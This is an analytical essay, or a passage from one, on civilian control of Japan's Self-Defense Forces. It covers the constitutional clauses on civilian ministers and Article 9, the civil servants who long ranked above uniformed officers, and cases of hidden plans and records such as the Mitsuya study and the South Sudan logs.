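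On 30 September a subcommittee of the House of Peers considered alternatives including the words for an ordinary person, a man of letters and a man of culture. One member, Kawamura Takeji, proposed *bunmin*, a new compound of the characters for "civil" and "people". Several scholars from the House explained the word to occupation officials at a secret meeting the next evening, and the subcommittee voted for it on 2 October. The change came so late that it is handwritten in a committee report in the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet*.

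### Who counts as a civilian

Kobayashi got his way, but the new word had no settled meaning. In a later opinion that Ogi quotes, the Legislation Bureau held that the clause excludes people who had been professional soldiers and were also deeply steeped in militarist thinking. The bureau admitted that critics might find this test unclear, but said that choosing ministers was too important for a mechanical rule and required judgement in each case. In practice, then, a prime minister who wants to appoint a former officer also decides whether that officer is a militarist.

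Politicians soon made use of the vagueness of the word "civilian". In 1953 the Progressive Party (Kaishintō), which favoured open rearmament, proposed a national defence council with at least two-thirds civilian members. The "civilians" it had in mind included the retired generals Imamura and Shimomura, the latter Japan's last army minister, and the retired admiral Nomura. Ogi thinks the party's reading followed naturally from the word's vagueness, since none of these men belonged to the new forces.

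After the SDF was founded in 1954, the government at first counted even its serving members as civilians, on the theory that the SDF was not a military. It gave up that position in 1965, and since then the clause has excluded anyone on active service. Retired members are eligible to be ministers. Nakatani Gen, who had served as a junior officer in the Ground SDF in the early 1980s, became head of the Defense Agency in 2001 and was defence minister from 2014 to 2016 and again from 2024 to 2025. Japanese law requires no interval between leaving the SDF and joining the cabinet, whereas American law makes former officers wait at least seven years before becoming secretary of defense, unless Congress grants an exemption.

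Allowing retired officers to serve as defence minister does not bring back the problem that the clause addresses. A prime minister can now appoint almost any member of the Diet to the post and dismiss him at will, so the SDF cannot leave it empty, as the imperial army could. A retired officer may well sympathise with his old service, as Groener did in Germany, but he depends on the prime minister who appointed him. The same clause in Germany would have barred Blomberg from becoming defence minister in January 1933 unless he had first left the army.

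The clause covers only ministers, however, and does not determine who advises them or passes on their orders. Japan left those tasks to the Internal Bureau, the defence agency's civilian staff. The constitution also has no rule on who commands the armed forces, because Japan was not supposed to have any. An ordinary law of 1954 gives the prime minister command of the SDF on behalf of the cabinet.

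### How Article 9 came to permit the SDF

In June 1946 Yoshida told the Diet that Article 9 renounced even wars of self-defence, because states had fought most recent wars in the name of self-defence. Four years later the Korean War broke out, American troops left Japan for the front, and MacArthur ordered Yoshida to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. It became the National Safety Force in 1952 and the Ground SDF in 1954. Yoshida's government held that a force was "war potential" only if it could fight a modern war, a position that became harder to maintain as the force acquired tanks and aircraft.

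Yoshida's successors made a more lasting argument, which Ōmura Seiichi, the minister in charge of defence, presented to the Diet in December 1954. The Legislation Bureau still reproduced it decades later in its collection of model answers, in the entry *憲法第9条と自衛権（自衛隊の合憲性）* (2021), on Article 9 and the right of self-defence. Ōmura argued that every independent state has a right to defend itself and that the constitution does not deny this right. On his reading, Article 9 renounces force as a means of settling international disputes, which does not include repelling an armed attack. Japan may therefore use force to repel an attack, and may maintain a force able to do so.

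The remaining obstacle to the SDF was the second paragraph of Article 9, which bans war potential outright. The government interprets "war potential" as anything beyond the minimum strength necessary for self-defence. It holds that the SDF stays within that minimum and is therefore lawful.

The government's reading differs from the Ashida reading, which had worried the Chinese delegation. The Ashida reading would let Japan have armed forces of any size as long as it kept them for self-defence, whereas the government's reading limits them, though nobody has put a number on the limit. Governments have said that it excludes intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers and attack aircraft carriers. An advisory panel recommended the Ashida reading to Prime Minister Abe Shinzō in 2014, but he refused to adopt it. The limit has still shifted over time. In 2022 the cabinet decided to acquire missiles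 that can strike bases in another country, and it held that these too were within the minimum needed for self-defence.

Japanese courts could have defined how much military force Article 9 allows, but they have mostly declined to. The leading case began in 1957, when demonstrators against the extension of an American air base at Sunagawa, near Tokyo, entered the base and prosecutors charged seven of them. In March 1959 the Tokyo District Court acquitted them, ruling that the American forces in Japan were unconstitutional war potential. The Supreme Court overturned this in December. It held that Article 9 leaves Japan its right of self-defence and that "war potential" means forces under Japan's own command, which the American forces were not. It added that courts should not review a highly political treaty, such as the one with the United States, unless it was clearly unconstitutional. The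 judges expressly left open whether Japan could have its own forces for self-defence, so the ruling did not approve the SDF, though politicians often cite it as if it did.

One court, the Sapporo District Court, held in 1973 that the SDF violated Article 9. The case concerned a missile base that the government planned to build in a protected forest at Naganuma. A higher court reversed the judgment in 1976. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the residents who had sued no longer had a legal interest in the case, and ended it, again without deciding whether the SDF was constitutional.

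Because the courts were reluctant to rule on Article 9, the cabinet and its Legislation Bureau have determined what it means in practice. The bureau had a reputation for independence and for keeping to its earlier interpretations, but the cabinet appoints its director.

### The reinterpretation of 2014

For decades the government said that Japan could use force only if it was attacked. It accepted that international law gave Japan a right of collective self-defence, meaning the use of force to help another country under attack, but held that exercising this right would exceed the minimum force the constitution allowed. Abe wanted to change this position, and in August 2013 he appointed Komatsu Ichirō, a diplomat from outside the Legislation Bureau, as its director, breaking the custom of promoting the deputy director.

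On 1 July 2014 the cabinet decided that Japan may also use force when an attack on a country with which it has close relations threatens Japan's survival and creates a clear danger of overturning its people's rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. As before, there must be no other suitable means, and Japan must use only the minimum force necessary. In September 2015 the Diet passed laws to put this into effect, with Nakatani defending them as defence minister. The laws require the Diet's consent before the SDF goes into action on this ground, though in an emergency the government may ask for it afterwards.

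Whether the cabinet was entitled to do this is still disputed. The bureau's entry on changing the interpretation of the constitution, *憲法解釈の変更* (2021), says that an interpretation must follow logically from the text, the drafters' purpose and the accumulated debate. Governments may take account of new circumstances but may not change an interpretation freely. The entry quotes one official, Sanada Hideo, who had told the Diet that there could logically be only one correct interpretation, and that the government could not pick from several the one that suited its policy. Abe's government argued that it had kept the old reasoning, under which Japan may do what its survival requires, and had applied it to a more dangerous world. Its opponents pointed out that earlier governments had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. In June 2015 three constitutional scholars, one of them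 invited by Abe's own party, told a commission of the House of Representatives that the bills were unconstitutional.

The critics seem to be right that the change broke the bureau's rule, at least as Sanada had stated it. But civilian control did not fail as it had in the 1930s, because the cabinet made the change in public, the Diet voted on it after months of debate, and no general forced either of them. The civilians clause in Article 66 keeps officers out of the cabinet, while Article 9 limits what the cabinet may order, and the cabinet has largely been the judge of that limit. Weimar's ministers hid their breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, but Japanese governments have mostly made their arguments for getting around Article 9 in public, which at least gives the Diet and voters a chance to object.

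### The push to amend Article 9

Japan has never amended its constitution, while Germany had amended the Basic Law about 60 times by 2019, according to Ishizuka. In Japan, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members of each house of the Diet and then a majority in a referendum.

In October 2025 the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), under Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae, formed a coalition with the smaller Japan Innovation Party. Their agreement led to a special council to draft an amendment to Article 9 (Sakaiya, 2026, *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*). In February 2026 the LDP won two-thirds of the seats in the House of Representatives by itself. In April Takaichi told her party that "the time has come" and that she hoped to have a proposal in sight by its next convention, which the party has since brought forward to February 2027.

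The coalition needs opposition votes to pass an amendment in the House of Councillors, where it does not have even a simple majority, according to *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (2026). The two coalition parties also have to settle their own differences first. According to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026), the LDP would leave Article 9 as it is and add an Article 9-2 that mentions the SDF. The Japan Innovation Party would delete Article 9's second paragraph, which bans war potential, and establish a national defence force instead. In November the two parties were still trying to reconcile these positions. The Diet's commissions had made more progress on a separate clause on emergencies, but they had not begun to draft the text of any amendment.

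The parties were far apart on constitutional revision at a sitting of the House of Councillors' commission on 4 November. Kitamura Tsuneo of the LDP called it "extremely abnormal" that voters had never had a say on revision, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), a Chinese state agency's account of a Japanese report. Konishi Hiroyuki of the Constitutional Democratic Party answered that the constitution's principles were universal and that the Diet should use them to protect the public. Yamazoe Taku of the Communist Party said that revision was not a priority for the public and that Takaichi's wishes were no reason to rush. On 3 November, the constitution's 80th anniversary, about 14,000 people demonstrated outside the Diet against amending it. Surveys on Article 9 suggest that many voters who support Takaichi do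 not share her wish to change it.

### Would naming the SDF strengthen civilian control?

In 2018, the LDP published a possible wording for Article 9-2. Under that draft, Article 9 would not prevent Japan from taking the measures necessary for its self-defence. Japan would maintain the SDF for this purpose under the prime minister as highest commander, and the SDF's actions would be subject to the Diet's approval and other controls, as the law provides.

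Supporters can point out that this would put civilian command into the constitution, which now has no rule on it. A future Diet can change the prime minister's powers over the SDF, or its own right of consent, by passing an ordinary law. History gives the argument some force, since officers could not use an article giving command to the prime minister the way the imperial army used the article giving command to the emperor. Sakaiya defends amendment on the broader ground of constitutionalism, arguing that when a constitution bans "land, sea, and air forces" in a country that has all three, governments learn that they can get around its text and may do the same with other articles.

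Opponents worry most that the amendment would loosen the limit on what the cabinet may order. The 2018 wording refers to "necessary" measures and omits "minimum". The LDP says that nothing would change, but a later government could argue that the new article overrides the old limit. Opponents also see some value in the SDF's doubtful legal status, because whenever the SDF expands, ministers have to explain to the Diet why it is still lawful. After an amendment, they would no longer have to do so. The amendment would also name the SDF in the constitution, as the Diet, the cabinet and the courts are named, although the defence ministry that oversees it is not. The promised controls would apply only "as the law provides", so an ordinary majority could still weaken them.

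Supporters of the amendment worry about officers who act without the cabinet. The amendment would probably help only a little with that, judging by what happened to Weimar's command articles. Opponents worry about a cabinet that uses force too readily, and here the amendment would more likely do harm, since it would weaken the one article that binds ministers. The opponents' worry seems more pressing today, because cabinets, not generals, made the 2014 and 2022 decisions that widened what the SDF may do.

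The Japan Innovation Party's version would remove the second paragraph of Article 9, and with it the ban on war potential and the "minimum necessary" standard that the Legislation Bureau interprets. Japan would then depend entirely on its rules about command and consent, as West Germany began to do in 1956.

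## Civilian officials above uniformed officers in Japan, and the 2015 change

For about sixty years, Japan placed civilian officials between the minister and the uniformed officers, a practice known as bureaucratic control. These officials worked in the Internal Bureau of the Defense Agency (the Defense Ministry since 2007). The constitution did not require this practice, as its civilians clause does not apply below the minister. The practice arose partly from a mistranslation.

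### How "civilian" came to mean "official"

The American advisers to the National Police Reserve of 1950 expected its headquarters to resemble their own defence department. Civilians would handle policy and money, officers would plan operations, and the two staffs would work side by side under a civilian head. Miyamoto (2005) writes in *Japanese "Civilian Control" in the Cold War Era* that the Japanese found this arrangement hard to understand. Masuhara Keikichi, the Reserve's first director, saw no point in separate civilian and military sections, since the police managed with a single staff under their chief.

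The Americans got a civilian headquarters with 100 officials and a uniformed staff of 500 to run the force. But the Japanese side translated "civilian control" as the superiority of civil servants, and put the uniformed staff under the officials instead of beside them. According to Dunn's *Civil-Military Relations in Japan* (2003), only civilians advised the director directly, while officers advised the civilians.

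The arrangement suited Prime Minister Yoshida, who wanted to keep the old army's influence out of the new force. He filled the top posts with men from the former Home Ministry, which had run the prewar police. Even the most senior uniformed officer, Hayashi Keizō, was a Home Ministry official who came from the Imperial Household Agency. He held that position until 1964, according to Musashi's *文民統制の変容と防衛省改革*, a study of how civilian control has changed since the war.

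### The rules of 1952 and 1954

In 1952 the law on the Reserve's successor, the National Safety Force, made the chiefs of staff the minister's military advisers. Officers and officials now had equal standing on paper, and Dunn describes their access to the top as equal. Miyamoto, however, points out that the Internal Bureau controlled legislation, personnel and the budget, and came between the chiefs and the minister even when the chiefs gave him advice. The law also barred former officers of the new forces from Internal Bureau posts at section chief level or above.

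Soon after the law took effect, the agency issued Directive No. 9, nominally to coordinate work between the bureaus and the uniformed staffs. In practice, it restricted officers' contacts with politicians and other ministries and left the agency's outside business to the Internal Bureau. Officers were not completely isolated at first, since they appeared before the Diet fairly often in the 1950s.

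The laws that founded the SDF in 1954 added the counsellors, senior officials (ten of them by 2004) who helped the minister decide basic defence policy. The bureau heads came from this group. Under Article 20 (later Article 12) of the agency's establishment law, they assisted the minister when he told the chiefs of staff to draw up plans, approved those plans, and supervised the services. Officials could not give orders to units. Officers argued that the article covered only the basic points of a plan and left the details to the chiefs, but the Internal Bureau interpreted it broadly enough to include operations.

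The Progressive Party insisted that the 1954 laws drop the ban on uniformed officers serving in the Internal Bureau, and critics in the Diet complained that the government was giving up civilian control. Kimura Tokutarō, the minister, replied that civilian control meant that politics came before the military, not that officials ranked above officers. He added that he did not intend to appoint any officers, which left his critics wondering why he wanted to lift the ban. The Internal Bureau decided its own appointments and continued to exclude officers for decades.

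### How officials stopped a build-up plan

From 1958 the agency bought equipment under multi-year plans. Akagi Munenori, the minister, let the uniformed staffs lead the drafting of the second plan, for 1962 to 1966. The first plan had favoured the army, but the second, which became known as the Akagi plan, put the air force first, the navy second and the army last. The navy hoped for a helicopter carrier.

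Civilian officials had several chances to stop such a proposal. They helped the minister draft his instructions to the chiefs, so they could narrow a proposal before anyone wrote it. Akagi's plan got past that stage but still needed funding and the minister's approval. Kaihara Osamu, who headed the Internal Bureau's defence section and would advise the minister on the plan, strongly opposed it. The Finance Ministry objected to the large increase in spending. Under Directive No. 9 the officers could hardly go to the Finance Ministry themselves, so they depended on the Internal Bureau to argue for the plan despite Kaihara's opposition.

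The agency had to rework the whole plan. The version the cabinet adopted reorganised the army into 13 divisions fairly cheaply and left out the helicopter carrier. Musashi sees this as typical of how officials cited tight budgets to cut back what the officers asked for.

The officials had blocked a minister as well as his officers. They could do so because they outlasted the ministers. From 1954 to 2009 the minister's post changed hands about 70 times, and the average minister lasted a little over nine months. The opposition attacked whoever held the post, and few leading politicians wanted it. Kaihara, meanwhile, moved on to run the secretariat of the National Defence Council, a committee of ministers. From there he helped defeat another ambitious plan, proposed by Nakasone Yasuhiro as minister in 1970.

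This picture of passive politicians may be exaggerated. Ogi's 2025 doctoral thesis, *戦後日本の文民統制と政策過程*, re-examines it and points out that the standard account assumes from the start that politicians took little part in defence policy. Yet in 1976 Sakata Michita, the only minister in those decades to serve two years in a row, pushed through a plan for a smaller force, sized to repel a limited attack, despite strong opposition from the officers. The idea itself, however, came from an official, Kubo Takuya.

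### How the system came apart

The agency's first officials had come from the police and other ministries, and many of them remembered the wartime army. In 1955 the agency began recruiting its own officials, who spent their careers working with the SDF and were less suspicious of it. The first of them to become the agency's top civil servant did so in 1988. After the Cold War the SDF also began to serve abroad, and ministers wanted to hear from the people who ran the missions. Prime Minister Hashimoto, who valued his contacts with officers, abolished Directive No. 9 in 1997.

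The first attempt to abolish the counsellors came in 2004, when Admiral Furusho Kōichi, the head of the Maritime SDF, proposed removing them and freeing the top joint officer from the civilian officials' control. The minister, Ishiba Shigeru, ordered a review. One officer told The Japan Times that a minister could always reject what the military told him, but asked, "How can one make a good decision without being given information?" Ishiba's successor decided to keep the system.

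Scandals in 2007 damaged the system more than the officers' arguments had. According to Penn and Masaki's *Uniformed Officers Gaining Control of Defense Ministry*, the Maritime SDF's staff had tried to conceal a mistake in published figures on fuel for foreign warships in the Indian Ocean. Moriya Takemasa, the ministry's top civil servant until that summer, turned out to have taken favours from a defence contractor. Officials had long justified their position by saying that the officers needed watching, which was harder to argue after Moriya's case. The government abolished the counsellors in 2009. That June, a draft reorganisation proposed making an officer one of the policy bureau's three deputy heads, which The Japan Times described as the first time an officer would hold so senior a post there.

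On 10 June 2015 the House of Councillors passed the amendment to Article 12. Under the old text, the heads of the secretariat and the bureaus helped the minister instruct the chiefs of staff, approve their plans and supervise the services. The new text removes that list and has the officials assist the minister "together with" the assistance that the chiefs of staff give him. Japan's Ministry of Defense describes policy advice and military advice as the two wheels of a cart, and maintains that the amendment only made an existing idea more explicit. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier practice, in which the civilian officials directed the chiefs.

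That October the ministry closed the civilian bureau that had overseen operations and moved most of its work to the Joint Staff, a mainly uniformed body. The Joint Staff now answers the Diet's questions about operations and deals with other ministries about them, work that Directive No. 9 had kept from officers. Some civilians moved with the work, and one holds a post equal in rank to the vice chief. The Diplomat (2015) expected such structural changes to matter more than that year's much better-known security laws, because the changes would largely determine how governments used the laws.

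### Politicians or officials?

In March 2015 Tsujimoto Kiyomi, an opposition member, reminded Defence Minister Nakatani that earlier prime ministers had called bureaucratic control an important form of civilian control, and asked whether he disagreed. Nakatani answered that "the meaning of civilian control is precisely control by the politicians", and said the minister and his political deputies could ensure it. Kimura had said much the same in 1954, though he had kept civilian officials above uniformed officers. The government also told the Diet that officials played an important part in supporting the minister but had never had authority to command units.

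Nakatani was probably right about the law. The constitutional scholar Kimura Sōta, quoted by Penn and Masaki, thought it difficult to call the change unconstitutional because the prime minister remained commander-in-chief. But he thought that people who risk their lives together form strong bonds and values of their own, so outsiders have to control them. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom objected to the amendment on practical grounds in a June 2015 protest. It argued that the Internal Bureau was a check on the officers, and that the government was weakening this check just as new laws would send the SDF further abroad, where a decision on the spot to use weapons could grow into a battle.

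A model by the political scientist Peter Feaver, which Sukegawa (2019), in *The Role of Civilian Defense Officials*, summarises, helps to show what such a check can do. Let *w* be what the military gains by doing what its civilian leaders want, and *s* the larger gain from doing what it prefers. Let *a* be the chance that the leaders find out, *g* the chance that they then punish it, and *p* the severity of the punishment. The military does as it is told when

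*w* > *s* − *a* × *g* × *p*.

Officials who read every plan raise *a*, and the lawyers feared that *a* would fall. But because the three terms multiply, finding out about a problem achieves little if nobody acts on it. During the Cold War, ministers seldom acted until the press or the opposition had made an issue of something. In 1978, for example, Kanemaru Shin removed the SDF's most senior officer, General Kurusu Hiroomi, for saying that commanders facing a surprise attack would have to act outside the law. Kurusu had said this publicly, so the Internal Bureau was not needed to discover it.

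### The joint operations command of 2025

Until 2025 the chief of the Joint Staff was both the minister's adviser on operations and the officer who passed on the minister's orders and made sure the units carried them out. The two jobs conflicted badly after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, when the chief had to brief political leaders in Tokyo while directing a relief force of about 100,000.

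In March 2025 the ministry opened a Joint Operations Command in Tokyo with about 240 staff. Its commander, initially General Nagumo Kenichirō of the Air SDF, directs the operations of all three services every day. Previously, the ministry had to form a joint task force for each large mission. The chief of the Joint Staff can now concentrate on advising the minister. The minister's orders still go through the chief to the new commander, who passes them to the units.

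This gives the minister one officer to advise on an operation and another to run it, so he can consult the adviser when the commander's account seems too optimistic. It also puts another senior officer between him and the units. Both officers are in uniform. Civilian officials have no place in the line of command and had none before, but they used to help draft the orders sent down it.

### What bureaucratic control achieved and what it cost

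Bureaucratic control achieved what Yoshida wanted. For decades officers did not run bureaus in the agency or bargain with politicians over policy, as the imperial army had constantly done. It is harder to judge how much credit the officials deserve, because the SDF also faced a suspicious public and had few operations to run. The officials also had more control over plans and budgets than over events. When a Soviet pilot landed his MiG-25 fighter in northern Japan in 1976, army leaders reportedly put local units on what amounted to a defence footing without a government order.

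As a result of this control, politicians knew little about the force they were responsible for. Dunn, a captain in the US Air Force, argues that control had become too tight, because politicians did not regard military advice as legitimate and so gave the SDF vague instructions. In December 2002 the government sent a destroyer with the advanced Aegis radar and missile system to support the American-led campaign in Afghanistan. It explained that the ship was newer and had better air conditioning than those already there. Dunn wonders whether military reasons had to be put in gentler terms before anyone could use them.

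Direct access for officers solves only part of this problem. Furuya's *政軍関係に関する一考察* (2020), a paper from the Defense Ministry's research institute, points out that practically nobody in Japan outside the SDF knows how to plan a military operation. A minister can choose among the options that officers bring him, but he cannot easily tell what they have left out. The Internal Bureau helped little with this, since it could reject a plan more easily than write a better one. Furuya proposes a permanent group of a dozen or so retired officers and engineers, outside the uniformed staffs, to give the minister a second opinion.

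The defence scholar Douglas Bland, whose work Sukegawa also discusses, thinks a minister benefits when officials and officers disagree in front of him. If they settle their differences beforehand, he receives a single proposal and has little left to decide. Japan may be moving toward this kind of prior agreement. Musashi finds that the two sides had been growing closer since the late 1980s, and the ministry now deliberately posts each in the other's offices. That closeness can also work against the minister, as it did when both officials and officers helped conceal the SDF's logs from South Sudan.

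## Secret plans and hidden records in Japan's Self-Defense Forces

The SDF has never started a war or tried to seize power. Its most serious conflicts with civilian control have been over hidden information, first about what its officers were planning and later about what its troops had seen abroad. Civilians often helped hide it, so these were not simply cases of soldiers deceiving their ministers.

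### The Mitsuya study

In 1963 officers of the Joint Staff, which coordinated the three services, ran a paper exercise called Mitsuya, or "Three Arrows", about a new war in Korea. In their scenario the fighting reached Japan as "indirect aggression", then a term for unrest stirred up by a foreign power. Japan and the United States immediately began consultations, and the cabinet met and put the SDF on standby for a defence operation. The officers also assumed that the Diet would pass emergency laws, about 87 by the usual count. Miyamoto describes these as a system of total national mobilisation that included controls on the economy and speech.

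Officers had good reason to study a war in Korea, since the last one had ended only ten years earlier and American forces had fought it from bases in Japan. But the Mitsuya officers had also worked out what the cabinet would decide and what the Diet would enact. Many members of the Diet remembered Japan's last mobilisation law, which had been in force during the Second World War.

On 10 February 1965 Okada Haruo, a Socialist, presented parts of the study in the Budget Committee of the House of Representatives. Prime Minister Satō Eisaku answered that it was a grave matter if such work had gone on without the government's knowledge. The opposition argued that the officers had exceeded their duties, and most newspapers suspected them of meddling in politics. Some editorials conceded, however, that Japan needed to think about its laws for an emergency.

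The opposition demanded the whole document, and the dispute held up the committee until the parties agreed to create a subcommittee to look into it. The government still refused to hand over the study. It said that the staffs had made it for their own use, so it was not an official Defense Agency document, and that parts of it were secret. The first reason somewhat helped the opposition's case, because if the study was unofficial, officers had drafted emergency measures for the whole country in a paper for which no minister was responsible.

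Ministers gave the subcommittee a list of the participants and a short explanation, and much of the content came out under questioning. For the rest, the opposition had to rely on the parts that Okada and his colleagues had obtained. A private research group first published the full section on emergency laws in a journal in 1988.

The government treated the leak as the offence. It set up a committee on protecting secrets under the agency's top civil servant, the administrative vice minister. It also disciplined the vice minister, the civilian head of the agency's secretariat and 24 officers for poor security, but punished none of them for planning what the Diet should do. The officers had kept the study from the Diet and apparently from the prime minister, and after February 1965 the government itself withheld it from the Diet.

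The subcommittee also discussed how little interest prime ministers and the Diet took in defence. The parties agreed that the Diet should have a special committee on defence, but not on its name, character or purpose. The idea came up again in 1972, when the government put three new types of aircraft into the budget before adopting the defence plan they belonged to, and the Budget Committee stopped work for about three weeks. Both houses set up security committees in 1980, and the lower house made its committee permanent in 1991. Miyamoto observes that they were not very active even then.

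### General Kurisu and the missing laws

For years after Mitsuya, ministers avoided ordering any war plan that the opposition could criticize. According to *Japan prepares defence plan* (1978), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the staffs of the three services had each unofficially studied how they would respond to an attack, but nobody had ordered them to make a comprehensive joint study. So officers went on planning without instructions, which was what the opposition had complained about in 1965.

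Ministers began to change this in the mid-1970s, partly because an opposition member alleged another secret in 1975, an agreement between Japanese and American officers on defending the sea lanes. Prime Minister Miki denied it, but said that the two countries needed to divide up the work and that their officers should discuss this under civilian control. Sakata, his defence minister, told the Diet he had been puzzled to find no outline for joint operations when he took office. In 1978, after three years of talks, the cabinet approved the first guidelines on defence cooperation with the United States.

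Emergency laws followed the same pattern. In 1977 the head of the Defense Agency, with Prime Minister Fukuda's approval, ordered a study of them, and in June 1978 his successor, Kanemaru, ordered a joint defense study.

A few weeks later General Kurisu (also spelled Kurusu), the chairman of the Joint Staff Council, said that units might have to take "supra-legal" action in a surprise attack, and he lost his post over the remark. Only the prime minister could order a defence operation, and he normally needed the Diet's consent first. Until he gave the order, no law clearly allowed a unit to fight back as a unit, so a commander under attack would have to wait for Tokyo or break the law.

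Kanemaru acted within days. In the National Security Archive's *Naotoshi Sakonjo Oral History Interview*, Sakonjo recalled that Kurisu was chairman when he joined the Joint Staff on 1 July and that General Takashina had replaced Kurisu by the 28th.

Kurisu was the only person in these episodes who hid nothing, and he was right that the law had a gap, which the agency was already studying. But he had also announced in advance that soldiers would decide for themselves when the law no longer applied. The Kwantung Army's officers had claimed much the same freedom in 1931, so a minister could hardly accept the remark, even though the worry behind it was sensible.

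Later in 1978 the agency published the principles of its study. The study would follow the minister's orders, stay within the constitution, and look only for legal gaps that stopped the SDF from doing its job. It would not consider martial law, conscription or controls on speech. The agency seems to have made this last promise in response to Mitsuya. It sorted the issues into those involving its own laws, those involving other ministries' laws (such as the traffic rules that a tank column would have to obey), and those that belonged to no ministry, such as evacuating civilians. It published its findings on its own laws in 1981 and on other ministries' laws in 1984, and passed the third group to the cabinet's security office in 1988.

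The Diet did not pass emergency laws until 2003 and 2004, with votes from the largest opposition party. The Mitsuya officers had assumed forty years earlier that a frightened Diet would approve such laws in a hurry. Instead, it debated them in peacetime, on bills from the cabinet. For most of those forty years, a commander facing a surprise attack would still have had the problem Kurisu had raised. But the laws' eventual passage suggests that the objection in 1965 had been less to emergency laws themselves than to officers writing them in secret.

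Officers at the time were bitter about their position. The Joint Publications Research Service's *Problems of Japanese Bureaucracy* (1979), an American government translation of Japanese magazine articles, includes an article by Kashiwagi Sakae on the Kurisu affair. A former senior officer told Kashiwagi that the uniformed side was an "oppressed race", and Kashiwagi wondered whether Kurisu's remark meant that officers were tired of putting up with their position. He considered both Mitsuya and the remark breaches of civilian control, but he noted that the Diet had taken up most such incidents, which could be evidence that the control worked. He was less sure that ministers had much control inside their own agency.

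### The South Sudan logs

In July 2016 fighting in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, killed hundreds of people, including two Chinese peacekeepers. About 350 Ground SDF engineers were serving there with a United Nations mission. Japanese law allows the SDF to take part in peacekeeping only while the parties to a conflict keep to a ceasefire, so whether there had been "combat" in Juba was a legal question as well as a military one. The contingent had been sending daily logs to Tokyo that would help to answer it.

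The journalist Fuse Yūjin asked the Defense Ministry for everything the troops had sent to Tokyo during the crisis. In August the ministry gave him some documents but left out the logs. He asked for the logs by name in October, and in December the ministry replied that they no longer existed. Its rules allowed staff to destroy such logs within a year once they had served their purpose, so the answer was plausible. According to The Japan Times, Joint Staff officials told reporters that the digital copies were gone too, because the logs had "ended their useful purpose".

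While Fuse was waiting, the cabinet gave the troops in South Sudan the new duty of rescuing aid workers and others under attack. This was the first use of the 2015 security laws. The Diet debated whether Juba was safe enough for this duty, but it had not seen what the troops there had written.

The logs still existed. According to Nishida's *Civilian Control "at Crisis"?*, the ministry's inspector general later found that the Ground Staff Office, the headquarters of the Ground SDF, knew when the first request came in that copies were on a shared server. The office decided not to release them, partly to protect sensitive details of the operation and partly to avoid the work of handling more such requests.

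The logs also carried no handling instructions, and anyone with access to the server could download them. People in the Ground Staff Office alone had kept 178 copies, 136 electronic and 42 on paper. When the governing LDP began asking questions, the office erased the logs still on the system to make the facts match what the ministry had already told Fuse.

Civilian officials then kept the truth from the minister, Inada Tomomi. She ordered the top civilian on the Joint Staff to check again whether any logs existed. His post, created in the 2015 reorganisation, was supposed to connect the minister with the uniformed staff, but he did not carry out the order, and the inspector general's report gave no reason. The Ground Staff Office later admitted to having some copies, but the administrative vice minister set this information aside on the ground that it was uncertain whether the ministry had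 to release them.

In February 2017 the ministry published logs that it said it had found on a Joint Staff computer. The word "combat" appeared repeatedly in their descriptions of the events in Juba. Inada told the Diet that she preferred "armed clashes", because "combat" would raise a problem under Article 9. In March the broadcaster NHK reported that the Ground SDF had held the logs all along. By then the government had announced that the troops would come home, which it said was because their road-building was complete and not because of the danger.

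How much Inada knew is still disputed. The inspector general could not rule out that somebody had mentioned the Ground SDF's copies at meetings with her in February, but found no evidence that she had approved hiding them. She denied that anyone had told her. She resigned on 28 July 2017, and the administrative vice minister and the Ground SDF's chief of staff left with her. Nishida counts five senior officials who lost their posts.

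The Ground Staff Office hid the logs from a journalist, then destroyed evidence when the ruling party asked about them. Two of the ministry's most senior civilians did not give the minister accurate information, and the Diet and the public were the last to find out. The officers could not have concealed the logs for long if these officials had done their jobs.

### The Iraq logs and later cases

Inada had also told the Diet in February 2017 that no logs remained from the Ground SDF's mission in Iraq, where its troops had worked in the town of Samawah from 2004 to 2006. A Ground SDF research unit found some the following month, but nobody told her, even though the inspector general was then investigating the South Sudan logs. Her successor, Onodera Itsunori, announced the discovery in April 2018 and published nearly 15,000 pages. Some of these also mentioned "combat" in Samawah, which the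 government had insisted was in a non-combat zone.

An inquiry led by one of the ministry's junior political appointees concluded in May that nobody had organised a cover-up. Inada had asked whether there were really no logs, but her staff passed this on so vaguely that the unit that found the logs did not treat it as an order. The ministry disciplined 17 people. Bad management explains this case better than it explains the South Sudan case, since nobody seems to have erased anything. But the minister had given the Diet false information, and nobody corrected it for a year.

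The ministry's rules now require it to keep the daily logs of overseas missions for ten years and then send them to the National Archives. A December 2017 cabinet guideline also generally requires all ministries to keep papers for at least a year if they would be needed to reconstruct how a decision was made. These rules do not help a minister if his staff do not tell him what the papers contain.

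That problem came back in July 2024, when the ministry disciplined 218 people and the head of the Maritime SDF resigned. Crews had let people without the proper clearance handle secret information, and divers had claimed allowances for dives they had not made. Kihara Minoru, the defense minister, then said he had only just learned that the SDF's own police had arrested four former divers months earlier. This time, the SDF had no secret operation to protect and no debate about Article 9 to avoid.

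### Is concealment a failure of civilian control?

Nishida thinks the South Sudan case was mostly about poor management. The officers had obeyed every political decision about the mission, including the decision to send them. They withheld the logs because they feared how the word "combat" would sound in the Diet, not because they wanted a different policy from the cabinet's. They had some reason to be afraid, because the debate focused more on that word than on events in Juba. On this view, Japan needs better rules for classifying documents, more openness from the SDF and ministers who take defence more seriously.

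There is much truth in this. The Reichswehr concealed its own policy until ministers joined in, whereas the Ground SDF concealed facts that would have embarrassed the cabinet. If anything, hiding the logs helped the cabinet while it was extending the mission, so it is hard to call that a military revolt.

Whatever the officers' motive, withholding the logs weakened the minister's control. Inada had to judge whether the ceasefire condition still held, and the logs were among the best evidence. When the ministry's staff held back the troops' reports in 2016, they made part of that decision for her. The consequences were much smaller than in 1931, when a general held back the emperor's order to the troops, but in both cases the person with the legal authority could not use it properly.

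Nishida's account of the officers' motive also counts against his conclusion. They worried that the logs would have a political effect on the mission, but the cabinet and the Diet are responsible for deciding whether a mission should continue despite its political effects. An officer who withholds a fact because voters might react badly to it has made a political choice, even if he is trying to protect the government's policy.

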